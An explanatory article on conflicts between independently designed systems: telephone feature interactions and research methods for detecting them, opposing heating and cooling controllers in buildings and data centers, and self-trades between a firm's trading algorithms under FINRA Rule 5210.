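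1. An event occurs, such as a second call to Bob's busy line. Each cocoon saves a copy of its feature, and the manager sends the event to all the features.
2. The manager collects the responses. If there are none, the call continues as if the manager did not exist. If two or more features respond, the manager suspects an interaction.
3. The manager takes one response and sends it to copies of the features, as though it had already happened. This may cause further responses, which the manager handles in the same way until no feature responds.
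4. The manager returns the features to their earlier state, a step known as rollback, and tries the next response. The results form a tree in which each branch is one way the call could continue.
5. After a choice of branch, the manager commits to it by sending the corresponding messages to the telephones.

On Bob's line, one branch plays him the call waiting tone and another forwards the call to his assistant. Bob hears nothing while the manager explores these branches, because the messages don't reach his phone until the last step. The manager also explores what follows when only one feature responds, since that response may trigger another feature.

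Detection was more developed than the methods for choosing a branch. Calder and colleagues describe the method as a simple precedence scheme, in which the features have a fixed ranking and the higher one takes priority. In the version that Reiff-Marganiec describes, a network operator chooses a branch the first time an interaction occurs, and the manager stores the decision for the next time. A fixed ranking ignores the circumstances of the call, and relying on the operator is impractical because a caller can't wait while an employee studies a tree.

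Reiff-Marganiec automated the choice of branch. His program removes duplicate branches, prefers branches that satisfy the most features, and uses priorities to narrow down the rest. Further rules remove branches with undesirable combinations of messages. The program needs information about what the messages mean, but not about how the features work internally.

Rollback requires that the features do nothing outside the system that the manager can't undo, and that all messages pass through one point. An office's private exchange meets the second condition, but the public network does not, and Reiff-Marganiec extended the method to systems with several points of control. Marples's approach also doesn't cover cases in which one feature hides an event from another, because the second feature then makes no response for the manager to compare.

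Tsang and Magill avoided the need for design documents in a different way. They ran each feature alone in a test environment and recorded its behavior as a "signature". A manager on the live network then used the signatures to detect and resolve interactions. This can work even for old software that nobody fully understands, because engineers can record the whole system as if it were one feature. However, the collection of signatures grows with every new feature, and the test environment can't reproduce features on other exchanges that might later join the same call.

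Griffeth and Velthuijsen had features negotiate instead of following a fixed ranking. A program called an agent represents each feature and has goals for the call. Suppose the goal of Alice's agent is to keep her number secret and the goal of Bob's is to identify the caller. One agent might propose showing Alice's name without her number, which would satisfy both. The agents exchange proposals and counterproposals until they find one that all of them accept. They can exchange these directly or through a negotiator that also suggests solutions from past cases, or they can give their goals to an arbitrator that decides alone. Griffeth and Velthuijsen focused on the negotiator version and built it on an experimental platform, the Touring Machine, but published no conclusive results.

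In a related method by Buhr and colleagues, the agents write their intentions on a shared "blackboard", where other agents can read and change them. Mitel used this technique in a commercial product, MediaPath. Amer and colleagues added a score from 0 to 100 for how desirable each outcome is, and in a conflict the outcome with the highest score wins. These methods require features that can communicate with each other, which existing telephone networks barely allowed. They also require the designers to know when two goals interfere.

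Many run-time projects resolved conflicts much more simply, by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defend this because losing a single call annoys the users at most, whereas searching for a better solution takes computing time and may still produce something they didn't expect. The argument depends on users being able to call again. Ending an emergency call could do real harm, and a conflict caused by the subscribers' settings will return on the next attempt.

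### Preventing conflicts through architecture

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave tried to prevent bad interactions by changing how features fit together. In their Distributed Feature Composition, or DFC, a call passes through a chain of features on its way from the caller to the person called. Juarez Dominguez, Godard and Day (2004), in *Model Checking the Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) Architecture in SPIN*, classify it as a pipe-and-filter architecture, a standard design in which each component receives a stream of data, may change it, and passes it on. (This kind of filter has nothing to do with the filtering of feature pairs.)

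Every feature in DFC uses the same protocol to communicate with its neighbours, so its developers don't need to know what those neighbours are. A feature with nothing to do passes messages along. If Bob's phone is busy, the busy signal travels back along the chain and reaches the nearest feature first. If that feature is call waiting, it can handle the second call itself, and forwarding receives the signal only if call waiting passes it on.

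Two features in the chain therefore never act on the same signal at the same moment, and their order determines which has priority. Engineers still have to choose that order, and either order can cause trouble, as the earlier examples of screening and forwarding showed. DFC makes the consequences of an order easier to work out, but it can't determine which ones a subscriber would prefer. It also works only for features that follow its protocol, so a company can't simply add its old software to the chain.

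Calder and colleagues listed DFC among the few approaches with results on an industrial scale. Architecture and model checking can also be used together. Juarez Dominguez and colleagues modelled DFC in the model checker SPIN, so that engineers could check the rules for connecting features as well as the features themselves.

### The contests of 1998 and 2000

Researchers had many methods and wanted to compare them on the same features. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) describes the first contest, which was part of a 1998 workshop and had six entries. The organizers published ten features in February and gave entrants five months to analyze them. They then added two features and gave entrants about two weeks to find the new interactions. Entrants had to use automated tools to look for interactions between pairs of features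 in the written requirements, before anyone had built the software.

Du Bousquet's team won with Lutess. They tested 78 configurations, the number of possible pairs among 12 features counting each feature paired with a copy of itself, and ran about a million test cases on each. They found 83 interactions, of which about three quarters were on the organizers' list of valid ones and 14 were invalid. They missed 19 valid interactions, more than a fifth of those the organizers believed existed.

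Most of the errors came from the statements of what each feature should do, not from the testing. For example, Teen Line restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team took this to mean that the subscriber should pay for no calls during those hours. A forwarded call broke this rule because the subscriber pays for it, but the organizers had never intended such a rule. The team also missed interactions with call waiting because they had not written down when a call ends. Hanging up ends the call for most features, but with call waiting the call can continue afterward.

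The way the team combined features also affected what they found. Suppose Alice subscribes to both call forwarding and a display of callers' numbers. When the exchange forwards one of her calls to Bob, the caller's number appears on Alice's phone even though Bob's phone rings. The team found this interaction in a version of the test where neither feature had priority. In another version, forwarding had priority and suppressed the number on Alice's display, so the interaction disappeared. A rule that resolves conflicts can therefore hide some of them from testers.

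The Feature Interaction Workshop kept the two phases for the Second Feature Interaction Detection Contest. The first phase ran from August 1999 to January 2000 and used ten features. The second lasted two weeks and added call transfer and group ringing, which makes several phones ring at once. The judges considered how many features a tool could describe and how many valid interactions it found. The contest attracted several submissions, according to *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000). The contest's features were fairly representative. Reiff-Marganiec compared them with 59 features of the PathStar server and found that they covered most of the same categories. The main gaps were dialling, ringing and computer telephony.

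The organizers of the second contest also encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features. This started a dispute about whether "true" three-way interactions exist, meaning ones that appear only when all three features are present. The answer affects how many combinations engineers need to check, since 12 features make 66 pairs but 220 groups of three.

Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini later proved in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection* that checking pairs is enough under certain conditions. In their framework, each feature is a rule that changes the system when a condition is true, and features act one at a time. Two features interact if one prevents the other from acting or if their order leads to contradictory results. In their example of a metro train, smoke sets off an alarm, the alarm applies the emergency brake, and another feature disables that brake in tunnels.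 The conflict is between the last two of these three features, so testing that pair reveals it.

The proof assumes that the test covers every state in which both features can act, including states that only a third feature would create. Suppose a telephone line has two bridge circuits and three features each need one. The three features cannot all run at once, but a tester who always starts with an idle line will find no conflict in any pair. To find the conflict by testing pairs, the tester must also start with one circuit in use.

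### Results by 2003 and later use

In a 2003 review, 14 years after the term "feature interaction problem" entered the research literature, Calder and colleagues asked whether the field had made significant progress. The pessimistic answer, they wrote, was that the problem remained unsolved. Most experiments covered only a few features and interactions that researchers already knew about, and few working systems used run-time methods. Some tools in the two contests had found unexpected interactions, but this was uncommon.

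They considered that answer incomplete. Formal methods had greatly improved researchers' understanding, particularly by showing that new features can invalidate what engineers had established about old ones. Attempts to write precise descriptions had also exposed designers' unstated assumptions. Many researchers accepted that automated tools could only direct engineers to the cases they should study by hand, so filtering had become the preferred way to organize the work.

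The amount of research on each approach did not match its apparent promise. For every paper on run-time methods, there were about two on software engineering methods and four on formal methods. The Touring Machine and MediaPath appeared to be the only industrial implementations of run-time methods. Calder and colleagues guessed that there might be so few because companies had dealt with most interactions during design and the necessary changes to the network were too expensive.

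Most of the known methods were suitable when a single provider owned all the services, because it had the designs and could change them. Between competing providers, only run-time methods that needed no detailed information would work. Calder and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had settled who should be responsible when services from several companies conflict on one customer's line.

It is hard to tell how much of this research companies adopted, because competition made them reluctant to discuss their methods. Chandra, Godefroid and Palm did apply model checking to other telephone software in use. *Software Model Checking in Practice* describes how they used VeriSoft, a Bell Labs tool, on Lucent's call-processing library for mobile networks, which ran on thousands of base stations and handled millions of calls a day. They present this as a study of checking large programs, not of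 feature interaction.

Research on feature interaction spread to other kinds of software. A 2014 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, still used call forwarding and call waiting as its standard example, but it also discussed systems such as cruise control. Calder and colleagues had already described a conflict between two systems in a car. When a thief hits the front of a parked car, the safety system treats the impact as a crash and unlocks the doors so that passengers can get out, even though the security system is supposed to keep the doors locked.

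## Why do heating and cooling controllers in one building fight?

A large building can have hundreds of controllers that heat, cool, dry or moisten the same air. Many exchange no messages, but each changes the air that others measure. They can therefore work against each other around the clock until somebody changes a setting.

### How a controller holds a temperature

A thermostat works by feedback, which means that it measures the effect of its last action and uses the measurement to adjust the next one. Pertzborn and Veronica (2021), in *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory*, divide a feedback loop into four parts. They wrote for users of a laboratory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where real cooling equipment serves simulated offices. One of the loops there works like this:

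1. The process is cooling. A fan blows air over a coil of pipes that contain cold water.
2. A sensor measures the temperature of the air after the coil.
3. A controller compares this temperature with the setpoint, which is the value it should hold, and calculates how far to open the water valve.
4. A motor moves the valve. This changes the air temperature, and the loop starts again.

The laboratory's controllers repeat the calculation every ten seconds. The difference between the setpoint and the measurement is the error, e. Most controllers in buildings calculate their output u by adding two terms:

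u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt

The first term is proportional action, which responds to the present error. Suppose a room loses 1 kW of heat through its walls, the heating setpoint is 22 °C, and Kp is 1 kW per degree. At 22 °C the error is zero, so the heater supplies nothing and the room cools. At 21 °C the heater supplies 1 kW, which matches the loss, so the temperature stops falling. Proportional action alone therefore leaves the room one degree below the setpoint.

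The second term, integral action, removes this offset. It adds up the error over time, so the heating keeps increasing as long as the room is too cold. The sum stops growing only when the error is zero, with the room at 22 °C, and it then keeps the heater at 1 kW.

If either the proportional gain (Kp) or the integral gain (Ki) is too large, the controller overcorrects. The temperature rises past the setpoint, falls below it and may keep oscillating, which engineers call hunting. To tune a loop, users of the NIST laboratory turn integral action off, raise Kp until the output oscillates, and then lower it until the oscillation stops. They then slowly add integral action.

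Pertzborn and Veronica note that a loop may need retuning after somebody adds or changes another controller. For example, two identical cooling units that measure the same air respond together and apply twice the correction. If a single unit begins to hunt at a gain of 1.5, an engineer can tune each one separately to a gain of 1 and see no hunting. Together, they act like one unit with a gain of 2 and hunt. Testing each unit alone would not reveal this, just as testing call screening before call forwarding existed could not reveal a conflict between them.

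### One room with two thermostats

Now suppose the room has a heater and a cooler, each with its own thermostat. One person has set the heating to 22 °C and another has set the cooling to 20 °C. The room still loses 1 kW, and we assume this loss is the same at every temperature to keep the arithmetic simple.

With proportional control of 1 kW per degree, the heater supplies 22 − T kilowatts at temperature T, and the cooler removes T − 20. The temperature is steady when the heating equals the cooling plus the loss:

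22 − T = (T − 20) + 1

This gives T = 20.5 °C. The heater supplies 1.5 kW, the cooler removes 0.5 kW, and the remaining 1 kW replaces the heat lost through the walls. Controllers that respond more strongly waste more energy. At 2 kW per degree, the heater supplies 2.5 kW and the cooler removes 1.5 kW.

A controller with integral action keeps adjusting its output until the room reaches its setpoint. The room can't be at 20 °C and 22 °C at once, so at least one controller keeps increasing its output until its machine reaches its limit. Suppose the heater is set to 22 °C and can supply at most 3 kW, while the cooler is set to 20 °C and can remove at most 5 kW. The heater ends up running at its full 3 kW. The cooler removes 2 kW, the walls lose 1 kW, and the room stays at exactly 20 °C.

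| Arrangement | Room temperature | Heating | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater alone at 22 °C, proportional, 1 kW per degree | 21 °C | 1 kW | 0 |
| Both, proportional, 1 kW per degree | 20.5 °C | 1.5 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Both, proportional, 2 kW per degree | 20.75 °C | 2.5 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Both, with integral action | 20 °C | 3 kW | 2 kW |
| Heater alone at 20 °C, with integral action | 20 °C | 1 kW | 0 |

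One kilowatt of heating would have kept the room at 20 °C with the cooler off. The thermometer reads the same either way, so it doesn't show that the heater is producing an extra 48 kWh of heat a day, which the cooler then removes. The person who set the cooling has the temperature they chose. The person who set the heating may turn it up further, but that has no effect because the heater is already at its limit.

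The machine with more spare capacity determines the temperature. If the cooler could remove only 1 kW, the room would warm to 22 °C, with the heater at 2 kW and the cooler at full capacity.

If a room's heating setpoint is above its cooling setpoint and one machine is clearly stronger, the room stays at that machine's setpoint and the occupants may have nothing to complain about. Ellis (2019), an engineer who inspects building systems, expects a different result in her trade-press column *Control Freak*. With heating set to 74 °F (23.3 °C) and cooling set to 72 °F (22.2 °C), she expects both valves to open fully and the room to miss both setpoints, so that uncomfortable occupants soon expose the mistake. This can happen only if full heating and full cooling balance at a temperature between the setpoints.

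Ellis also describes what happens when the heating and cooling setpoints are both 72 °F. The heating coil warms the room slightly too much, so its valve closes and the cooling valve opens. The cooling coil then cools the room slightly too much, and the cycle repeats. The cause is delay, since a coil full of hot water keeps heating the air after its valve closes. The room stays close to 72 °F, but the cycling wastes energy and wears out the valves.

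### Open offices and reheated air

Heating and cooling controllers can work against each other in an open-plan office. Engineers divide a building into zones, each with its own controller, and Pertzborn and Veronica point out that one large open room may contain several zones. Suppose the zone by the windows has a setpoint of 22 °C and the zone in the middle has one of 20 °C. If the moving air carries 0.5 kW between them for each degree of difference, 1 kW flows constantly from the window zone to the middle. The window zone's heater has to replace that heat and the middle zone's cooling has to remove it, even though both zones are at their setpoints.

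Setting both zones to 21 °C would stop the flow. The building might still need both heating and cooling, because people and computers can make the middle too warm even in winter, when the desks by the windows need heat. The occupants may also prefer different temperatures, in which case the extra energy makes them more comfortable.

A version of this problem also occurs in central air systems, where one fan sends cool air to many zones and a local coil reheats the air for any zone that would otherwise get too cold. Suppose the central system supplies air at 13 °C because a crowded meeting room needs it, while two other zones need air at 16 °C and 18 °C. Their coils must warm the air by three and five degrees. When the meeting ends, the central system could supply air at 16 °C, and then only one zone would need reheating, by two degrees. If the supply stays at 13 °C, the local coils keep reheating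 air that the central system has cooled more than necessary.

BetterBricks' *Common Opportunities* (2017), a guide for building operators, estimates that supply air one degree Fahrenheit too cold costs about $1,000 a year in a system that moves 20,000 cubic feet of air a minute for ten hours a day, five days a week. Warming that much air by one degree takes about 6.3 kW. Over 2,600 hours, this comes to roughly 16,500 kWh, or $990 at the guide's price of 6 cents per kWh. The calculation assumes that all the air needs reheating and leaves out the cost of the unnecessary cooling.

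Reheating also uses up capacity. BetterBricks warns that an operator may have to start a larger chiller when a smaller one would have been enough, or run both a boiler and a chiller when the building needs neither. A company that pays for all of this has a reason to look for the waste, but if the landlord pays for the chiller and the tenants pay for the electric reheating, each bill shows only part of the waste.

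### Computer rooms

Computer rooms often have several cooling units, and many of these can heat, cool, humidify and dehumidify. ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments*, guidance from a US government energy-efficiency program, describes how two neighbouring units can fight:

1. The first unit measures too much moisture. It chills the air until water condenses, which also makes the air too cold, so it reheats the air.
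2. The second unit measures too little moisture and adds steam. The steam warms the air, so this unit has to cool it.
3. The first unit again measures too much moisture, and the cycle starts over.

ENERGY STAR repeats the claim that this situation is "extremely common", but the phrase comes from a 2003 white paper by APC, which sells data-center equipment, and is the company's judgement rather than a count. The Electric Power Research Institute (2015) also warned that independently controlled units can heat, cool, humidify and dehumidify at the same time.

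Controllers can fight because a sensor has drifted. Many managers used to keep relative humidity between 45% and 50%. Suppose the true value is 48%, but one unit's sensor reads three points too high and another's reads four points too low. The first unit measures 51% and dries the air, while the second measures 44% and humidifies it. *Mechanical*, a set of design recommendations for data centers, lists failed sensors and incorrect setpoints among the causes of such fights.

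The drifted sensor is a small malfunction here. Alone, the first unit would keep the room about three points too dry, and probably nobody would notice. The large waste begins only when another unit puts the moisture back.

The units can also fight when both sensors are accurate, because relative humidity depends on temperature. Suppose all the air in the room contains the same amount of water, enough to start condensing at 10 °C. Its relative humidity is about 52% near a unit where the air is 20 °C and about 41% near one where it is 24 °C. If both units add moisture below 45% and remove it above 50%, the first dries the air while the second moistens it. Both units have the same humidity target, so giving them the same reading would end the conflict.

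Bell and Federspiel (2009), in *Demonstration of Datacenter Automation Software and Hardware (DASH)*, explain that cooling units in computer rooms normally measure the temperature of the warm air returning to them, although the owner cares about the air entering the servers. Operators often mistake the return setpoint for the supply air temperature, and they tend to set it very low to protect the hottest server. The units then overcool the room even though they meet their setpoints.

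### Heating and cooling on purpose

Sometimes a building needs to cool and reheat the same air, usually to dehumidify it. Air at 24 °C and 60% relative humidity starts to lose water when it cools below about 16 °C. A machine can chill this air to 10 °C, drain off the water and reheat the air to 22 °C so that the room doesn't get cold. The air is then at about 46% relative humidity.

In cold weather, some air handlers warm the incoming air before it reaches the cooling coil, to protect the coil from damage. The NIST laboratory also heats and cools the same air, because it uses electric heaters and steam humidifiers to simulate the computers and people in a real office.

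Whether reheating is useful depends on the building. Servers produce so much heat that air chilled for drying soon warms up anyway, so ENERGY STAR recommends disabling reheat on every cooling unit in a data center. California prohibits reheat in new data centers. A program that looks for conflicts between heating and cooling must therefore take into account what the heating is for, as well as whether it is on.

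### How common are these fights?

The largest count of problems in commercial heating and cooling comes from *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and its partners. It used records from fault-detection software, which checks a building's sensor readings and control signals against rules and reports anything suspicious. Six software providers and one large property owner supplied data on 3,660 air handlers (central units with fans and coils), 53,865 terminal units (which adjust the air for single zones) and 7,974 rooftop units. The published results leave out the rooftop units.

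*What We Learned From Analyzing 18 Million Rows* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a database in which each row is one fault on one machine on one day. To make the suppliers' records comparable, the team reduced 1,563 fault names to 182 and counted each fault once per machine per day, whether it had lasted one hour or 24. They had at least a year of data for 90% of the buildings.

On an average day, the software reported at least one fault on 40% of the air handlers and 30% of the terminal units. The most common problem was a supply air temperature that didn't match its setpoint, which 55% of the air handlers had at least once. The software reported a faulty cooling valve on 35% of the air handlers and a faulty heating valve on 22%. These percentages include every kind of failure, so a hunting valve counts the same as a stuck or leaking one.

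*Analysis of Automated Fault Detection and Diagnostics Records* (Ebrahimifakhar, Yuill and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the project, reports that 8% to 9% of reheat valves were hunting in any given month, with no obvious seasonal pattern. Simultaneous heating and cooling ranked tenth among the 34 types of air-handler fault in the data.

The paper presents these results as preliminary. Three software providers had supplied data by then, but only one monitored air handlers and terminal units. The hunting figure therefore comes from only 131 buildings and depends on how that company's software defined hunting.

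It also isn't a count of conflicts between controllers. One badly tuned valve can hunt on its own, and a cooling valve stuck open can cause simultaneous heating and cooling, as Ebrahimifakhar and colleagues point out. Conversely, the heater and cooler that work against each other while holding a room at a steady 20 °C wouldn't appear in a list of hunting valves.

The later, larger results have similar limits. Crowe and colleagues warn that the software can raise false alarms or report one cause as several faults, and that different products use different thresholds. The buildings were also not a representative sample. Owners who pay for fault detection may look after their buildings better than most, so the average building may have more faults.

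### What the fights cost

Most measurements of savings also include the effects of other improvements. Bell and Federspiel tested new controls in a computer room at the California Franchise Tax Board, the state's income tax agency. Twelve cooling units served the room, with almost six times the cooling capacity the computers needed. The researchers put temperature sensors near the tops and bottoms of the server racks and added software that used the readings to change the units' setpoints and switch units on and off.

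The researchers measured energy use for two weeks before and after each change. The software cut fan energy by 59.6% and cooling energy by 13.6% from their original levels. It cost $56,824 and saved an estimated $30,564 a year. One of the two authors worked for Federspiel Controls, so these figures come partly from a vendor.

Ending conflicts probably accounts for only a small part of the savings. The staff had already turned off humidity control and reheating most of the time, so the units generally didn't fight over humidity. The researchers still recorded swings in supply air temperature, which they attributed to interactions between units. But much of the fan energy must have gone to units the room didn't need, and the software could save that energy by switching them off. Heat exchange with the rest of the building may also have affected the cooling figure.

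ENERGY STAR cites a case closer to the humidity problem. The bank BNY Mellon switched the humidity target in one of its data centers from relative humidity to dew point, the temperature at which water starts to condense. Unlike relative humidity, the dew point doesn't change when the same air gets warmer. After the switch, the humidifiers ran 20% of the time, down from 80%. These figures don't measure energy use, and some of the earlier humidifying may have been simply unnecessary, rather than a response to another unit removing moisture.

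Crowe and colleagues cite a median whole-building energy saving of 9% from fault-detection software. That figure covers everything the software helped people fix, including faulty sensors and lights and fans left on overnight. The share that came from stopping machines from undoing each other's work is unknown.

### How engineers find them

The simplest way to detect simultaneous heating and cooling is a rule that compares valve positions. An engineer might program the building's computer to raise an alarm when a heating valve and a cooling valve on the same air stream have both been more than 10% open for half an hour, unless the system is dehumidifying. The delay prevents alarms while one valve is closing and the other is opening. The rule should also cover the dampers that let in outdoor air, because cold outdoor air can counteract the heater even when the chiller is off.

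The computer usually records the valve position it ordered, which may differ from the real one, so a heating valve recorded as shut can still leak hot water. Engineers can check for this by measuring the air temperature on both sides of the heating coil. If the valve is supposed to be shut and the air still gets two degrees warmer as it passes the coil, that is evidence of a leak. Ebrahimifakhar and colleagues note that leaks are harder to diagnose in winter, when hot water should be flowing much of the time.

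The rule for reheating has to compare the central unit with all its zones. If every zone is reheating its air, the central supply is colder than any of them needs. But if one zone needs the full cooling while the others reheat, the supply air may already be as warm as that zone allows.

A program can detect hunting by counting how often a valve changes direction, ignoring movements below a minimum size. The readings must be frequent enough to catch the swings, because a valve that opens and closes every ten minutes can look still in readings taken every ten minutes. To find out whether two controllers are causing the hunting, an engineer can hold one valve in place and see whether the other settles.

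An engineer can use an energy balance to detect a steady fight that involves equipment the building's computer doesn't control, such as a portable heater under a desk. The engineer uses the weather and the insulation to estimate how much heat a room should need, then compares the estimate with the heat supplied. In the room with two thermostats, the estimate is 1 kW but the heater supplies 3 kW, and the cooler removes the extra 2 kW. The method works best when the wasted heat is large compared with the error in the estimate. If a building loses 100 kW and the estimate may be off by 20%, the method can't reveal 2 kW of waste.

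Gradually reducing the heating from 3 kW to 1 kW shows that 2 kW of it was unnecessary, because the cooling falls from 2 kW to zero while the temperature stays the same. Switching the heater off is quicker but can mislead. The room still loses 1 kW, so it would get colder than 20 °C even after the cooler stopped, and the engineer might conclude that all the heating had been necessary.

Researchers need data with known faults to test such rules. Berkeley Lab's *LBNL Fault Detection and Diagnostics Data Sets* provide this for several kinds of equipment, with labels showing which faults were present and when.

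Finding faults is useful only if someone has time to deal with them. Crowe and colleagues report an average of 245 faults per building per month. Berkeley Lab's *How Faulty are Commercial Buildings?* describes an office with eight air handlers and 175 terminal units, where the software produced 98,234 daily fault records in a year, or about 269 a day. But about a third of the terminal units in the study accounted for 80% of the terminal-unit records, so operators could start with the worst units.

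### How engineers stop them

The standard remedy for opposing thermostats is a dead band, a gap between a lower heating setpoint and a higher cooling setpoint in which neither system runs. If the heating setpoint is 20 °C and the cooling setpoint is 22 °C, the heater keeps the room with the 1 kW loss at 20 °C and the cooler stays off. The gap must be wider than the usual overshoot. If leftover heat in the coil warms the room to 0.8 degrees above the heating setpoint, the cooling would still start with a gap of half a degree.

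Old thermostats with separate heating and cooling levers had a mechanical stop that kept the two settings about 4 °F (2.2 °C) apart. Ellis warns that modern software can remove this protection by letting operators set both values freely. She prefers to have the operator choose one temperature and the software put the heating setpoint 1 °F below it and the cooling setpoint 1 °F above it. Occupants have to accept that the temperature will drift a little between the two setpoints.

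For computer rooms, ENERGY STAR suggests having only two units, far from each other, control humidity, or a single unit in a small room. The other units keep cooling but do not deliberately add or remove moisture. If only one unit controls humidity, though, a bad sensor can make the whole room too dry or too damp, and no other unit will correct it. Measuring dew point and allowing a wider range of humidity also make fights less likely.

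Some data centers have stopped controlling humidity altogether, but their owners still need to monitor it. ENERGY STAR cites a ten-month Intel trial in which humidity varied from 4% to over 90% without an increase in server failures. But it also cites a study of nine Microsoft data centers, in which those in hot, humid areas with the dampest indoor air had disk failure rates 107% to 260% higher than the best site.

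Larger systems need coordinated setpoints. The standard control sequences in Guideline 36, published by ASHRAE, the American society for heating and cooling engineers, use one control loop to operate an air handler's heating and cooling valves in sequence. In simplified form, the controller calculates a single number and opens the heating valve if it is negative or the cooling valve if it is positive. Since the number can't be both, the controller never orders both valves open at once.

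The guideline also coordinates central cooling with the zones. Zones that are too warm send requests for colder air, and the central unit gradually raises its supply temperature when it gets few requests. This reduces reheating, but one zone with a bad sensor could keep requesting cold air that all the others then have to reheat. The guideline therefore lets engineers set a number of requests for the central unit to ignore. Crowe and colleagues describe a similar problem with airflow, where a few terminal units that get too little air can cause adjustments across all of them and increase energy use.

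The central machines can also work best at conflicting settings. In an example from Pertzborn and Veronica, an air handler performs best with water at 1.7 °C, while the chiller that supplies it performs better when producing water at 12.8 °C. A dead band can't help because both machines must use the same water. NIST built its laboratory partly to test software agents that take turns proposing a setting for their own machine. The other agents calculate how the proposal would affect their equipment and the total cost, and the first agent then decides whether to adopt it. In an earlier simulation of a single day, Kelly and Bushby found that such agents could cut energy costs by 21% compared with a system without optimization, though they cautioned that the saving depended on the details of that system.

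## What happens when a firm's trading algorithms trade with each other?

A trading firm's programs can cancel each other out. Many firms run several programs that trade the same stock or bond for different reasons. If one sells while another buys, the firm may end up on both sides of a single trade, paying a fee and still owning what it owned before.

### How two orders from one firm meet

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the open offers to buy and sell. A trader who is willing to wait adds an order with a price limit to the book, while a trader in a hurry accepts a price already there. The exchange's matching engine, a program that pairs buyers with sellers, gives each incoming order the best available price. If several orders in the book have the same price, the oldest usually trades first.

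Suppose the book for a stock looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.02 | 500 | An outside trader |
| Sell | $20.01 | 500 | The firm's market-making program |
| Buy | $20.00 | 500 | An outside trader |

A firm's market-making program earns money by selling at slightly higher prices than it buys at. The firm also has a trend-following program, which buys when it predicts that the price will rise. The trend-following program sends an order to buy 500 shares at up to $20.02, and the matching engine pairs it with the cheapest offer, which came from the market-making program.

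When one of a firm's algorithms buys 500 shares from another at $20.01, the firm moves $10,005 between its own accounts and owns as many shares as before. If the exchange charges 0.3 cents a share for the incoming order and pays 0.2 cents a share for the resting order, the firm pays $1.50, gets back $1.00 and loses 50 cents. The public record shows that 500 shares changed hands at $20.01, although their owner is the same.

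Each program's own records look fine, since the market-making program sold as intended and the trend program bought as intended. But if the price rises by ten cents, the trend program gains $50 and the market-making program loses $50, so the firm earns nothing even though the trend program predicted the rise correctly.

Principal trading firms trade with their own money, often at high speed, and commonly run several algorithms at once. One algorithm might specialize in placing orders at the best price in the book, while another starts trades when certain conditions occur. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by staff from the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other US agencies, suggests that such firms account for most self-trading because they run several algorithms.

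### Self-trades and wash trades

A self-trade happens when orders from the same firm meet by accident, while a wash trade is arranged to deceive others. A person who wants a stock to look popular can repeatedly sell it to himself with almost no risk, which raises the published volume. US law prohibits this. The two kinds of trade can look identical in an exchange's records, so investigators have to find out what the people behind the orders knew and intended.

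*In the Matter of Coinbase Inc*, a 2021 order from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, describes two programs that Coinbase, a digital-currency company, ran on its own exchange between 2015 and 2018. The Hedger bought and sold currency so that Coinbase had enough for its brokerage customers. The Replicator copied other traders' orders from busy markets into quieter ones, to make trading there easier. The programs had independent purposes, but they sometimes traded with each other.

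Over six weeks in 2016, a Coinbase employee traded Litecoin for Bitcoin between his own accounts to make a new market look active. His trades made up between 0.62% and 99% of that market's daily volume.

The CFTC treated the employee's trades as deliberate wash trading. It found that Coinbase had recklessly included trades between the Hedger and the Replicator in the prices and volumes it published, but did not accuse the company of matching the two on purpose. Other companies, including the publishers of Bitcoin price indexes, used the published figures. Coinbase agreed to pay $6.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty covered both matters, so the order doesn't show what Coinbase would have paid for the accidental trades alone.

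### The American rule for securities firms

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for US securities firms. In August 2013 it proposed to treat trades between a firm's own orders as "wash sales" that were generally not genuine, even when nobody meant to deceive. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve FINRA's rules, describes the proposal and the objections to it in *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2013). After an industry group complained that "wash sale" implied fraud, FINRA changed the term to "self-trade" and accepted that such trades are generally genuine.

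The result is Supplementary Material .02 of Rule 5210, which took effect on August 25, 2014. Rule 5210 forbids firms to report trades they don't believe to be genuine. As FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* words it, the supplement has three main parts:

- Self-trades between unrelated algorithms, or between separate trading strategies, generally count as genuine.
- A firm must have procedures to review its trading for, and prevent, a pattern of self-trades from one algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones.
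- Algorithms in the smallest unit of a firm's system of internal controls are presumed to be related.

FINRA (2014) based this presumption on the expectation that algorithms in one unit can communicate or have the same supervisors. A firm can try to rebut it by showing, for example, that different people manage the algorithms or that information barriers separate them.

Firms often have good reasons to keep strategies separate, so FINRA didn't try to stop every self-trade. As the SEC reports the argument, a firm's desks and algorithms may have different and sometimes competing objectives, and they "deliberately do not interact with each other" before sending orders. One desk might buy a stock to hold for a year because it likes the company's accounts, while another sells the same stock to profit from a price movement that lasts seconds. If their orders meet, each still reflects a real opinion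 about the price.

The argument for a rule was that self-trades can mislead everyone else. FINRA had found a number of cases in which self-trades made up more than 5% of a security's volume for the day. It also believed that firms would rather let self-trades continue than pay to prevent them. The example above shows why, since the trade costs the firm only 50 cents, while the misleading volume figure harms other traders.

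Some critics thought the rule was too weak. An anonymous commenter argued that regular self-trades are a predictable result of how firms choose to trade, not mistakes, so firms should pay to prevent them. The SEC initially doubted that the proposal would solve the problem, because it excluded all "unrelated" algorithms and gave little explanation of the term.

Trading groups had the opposite concern. One warned that algorithms would need access to each other's orders to avoid trading with each other, which would take substantial development work. Another argued that firms define units of internal control for reasons other than whether the strategies inside them are related. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change, as Modified by Amendment No. 1* (2014) accepted FINRA's position as a reasonable balance.

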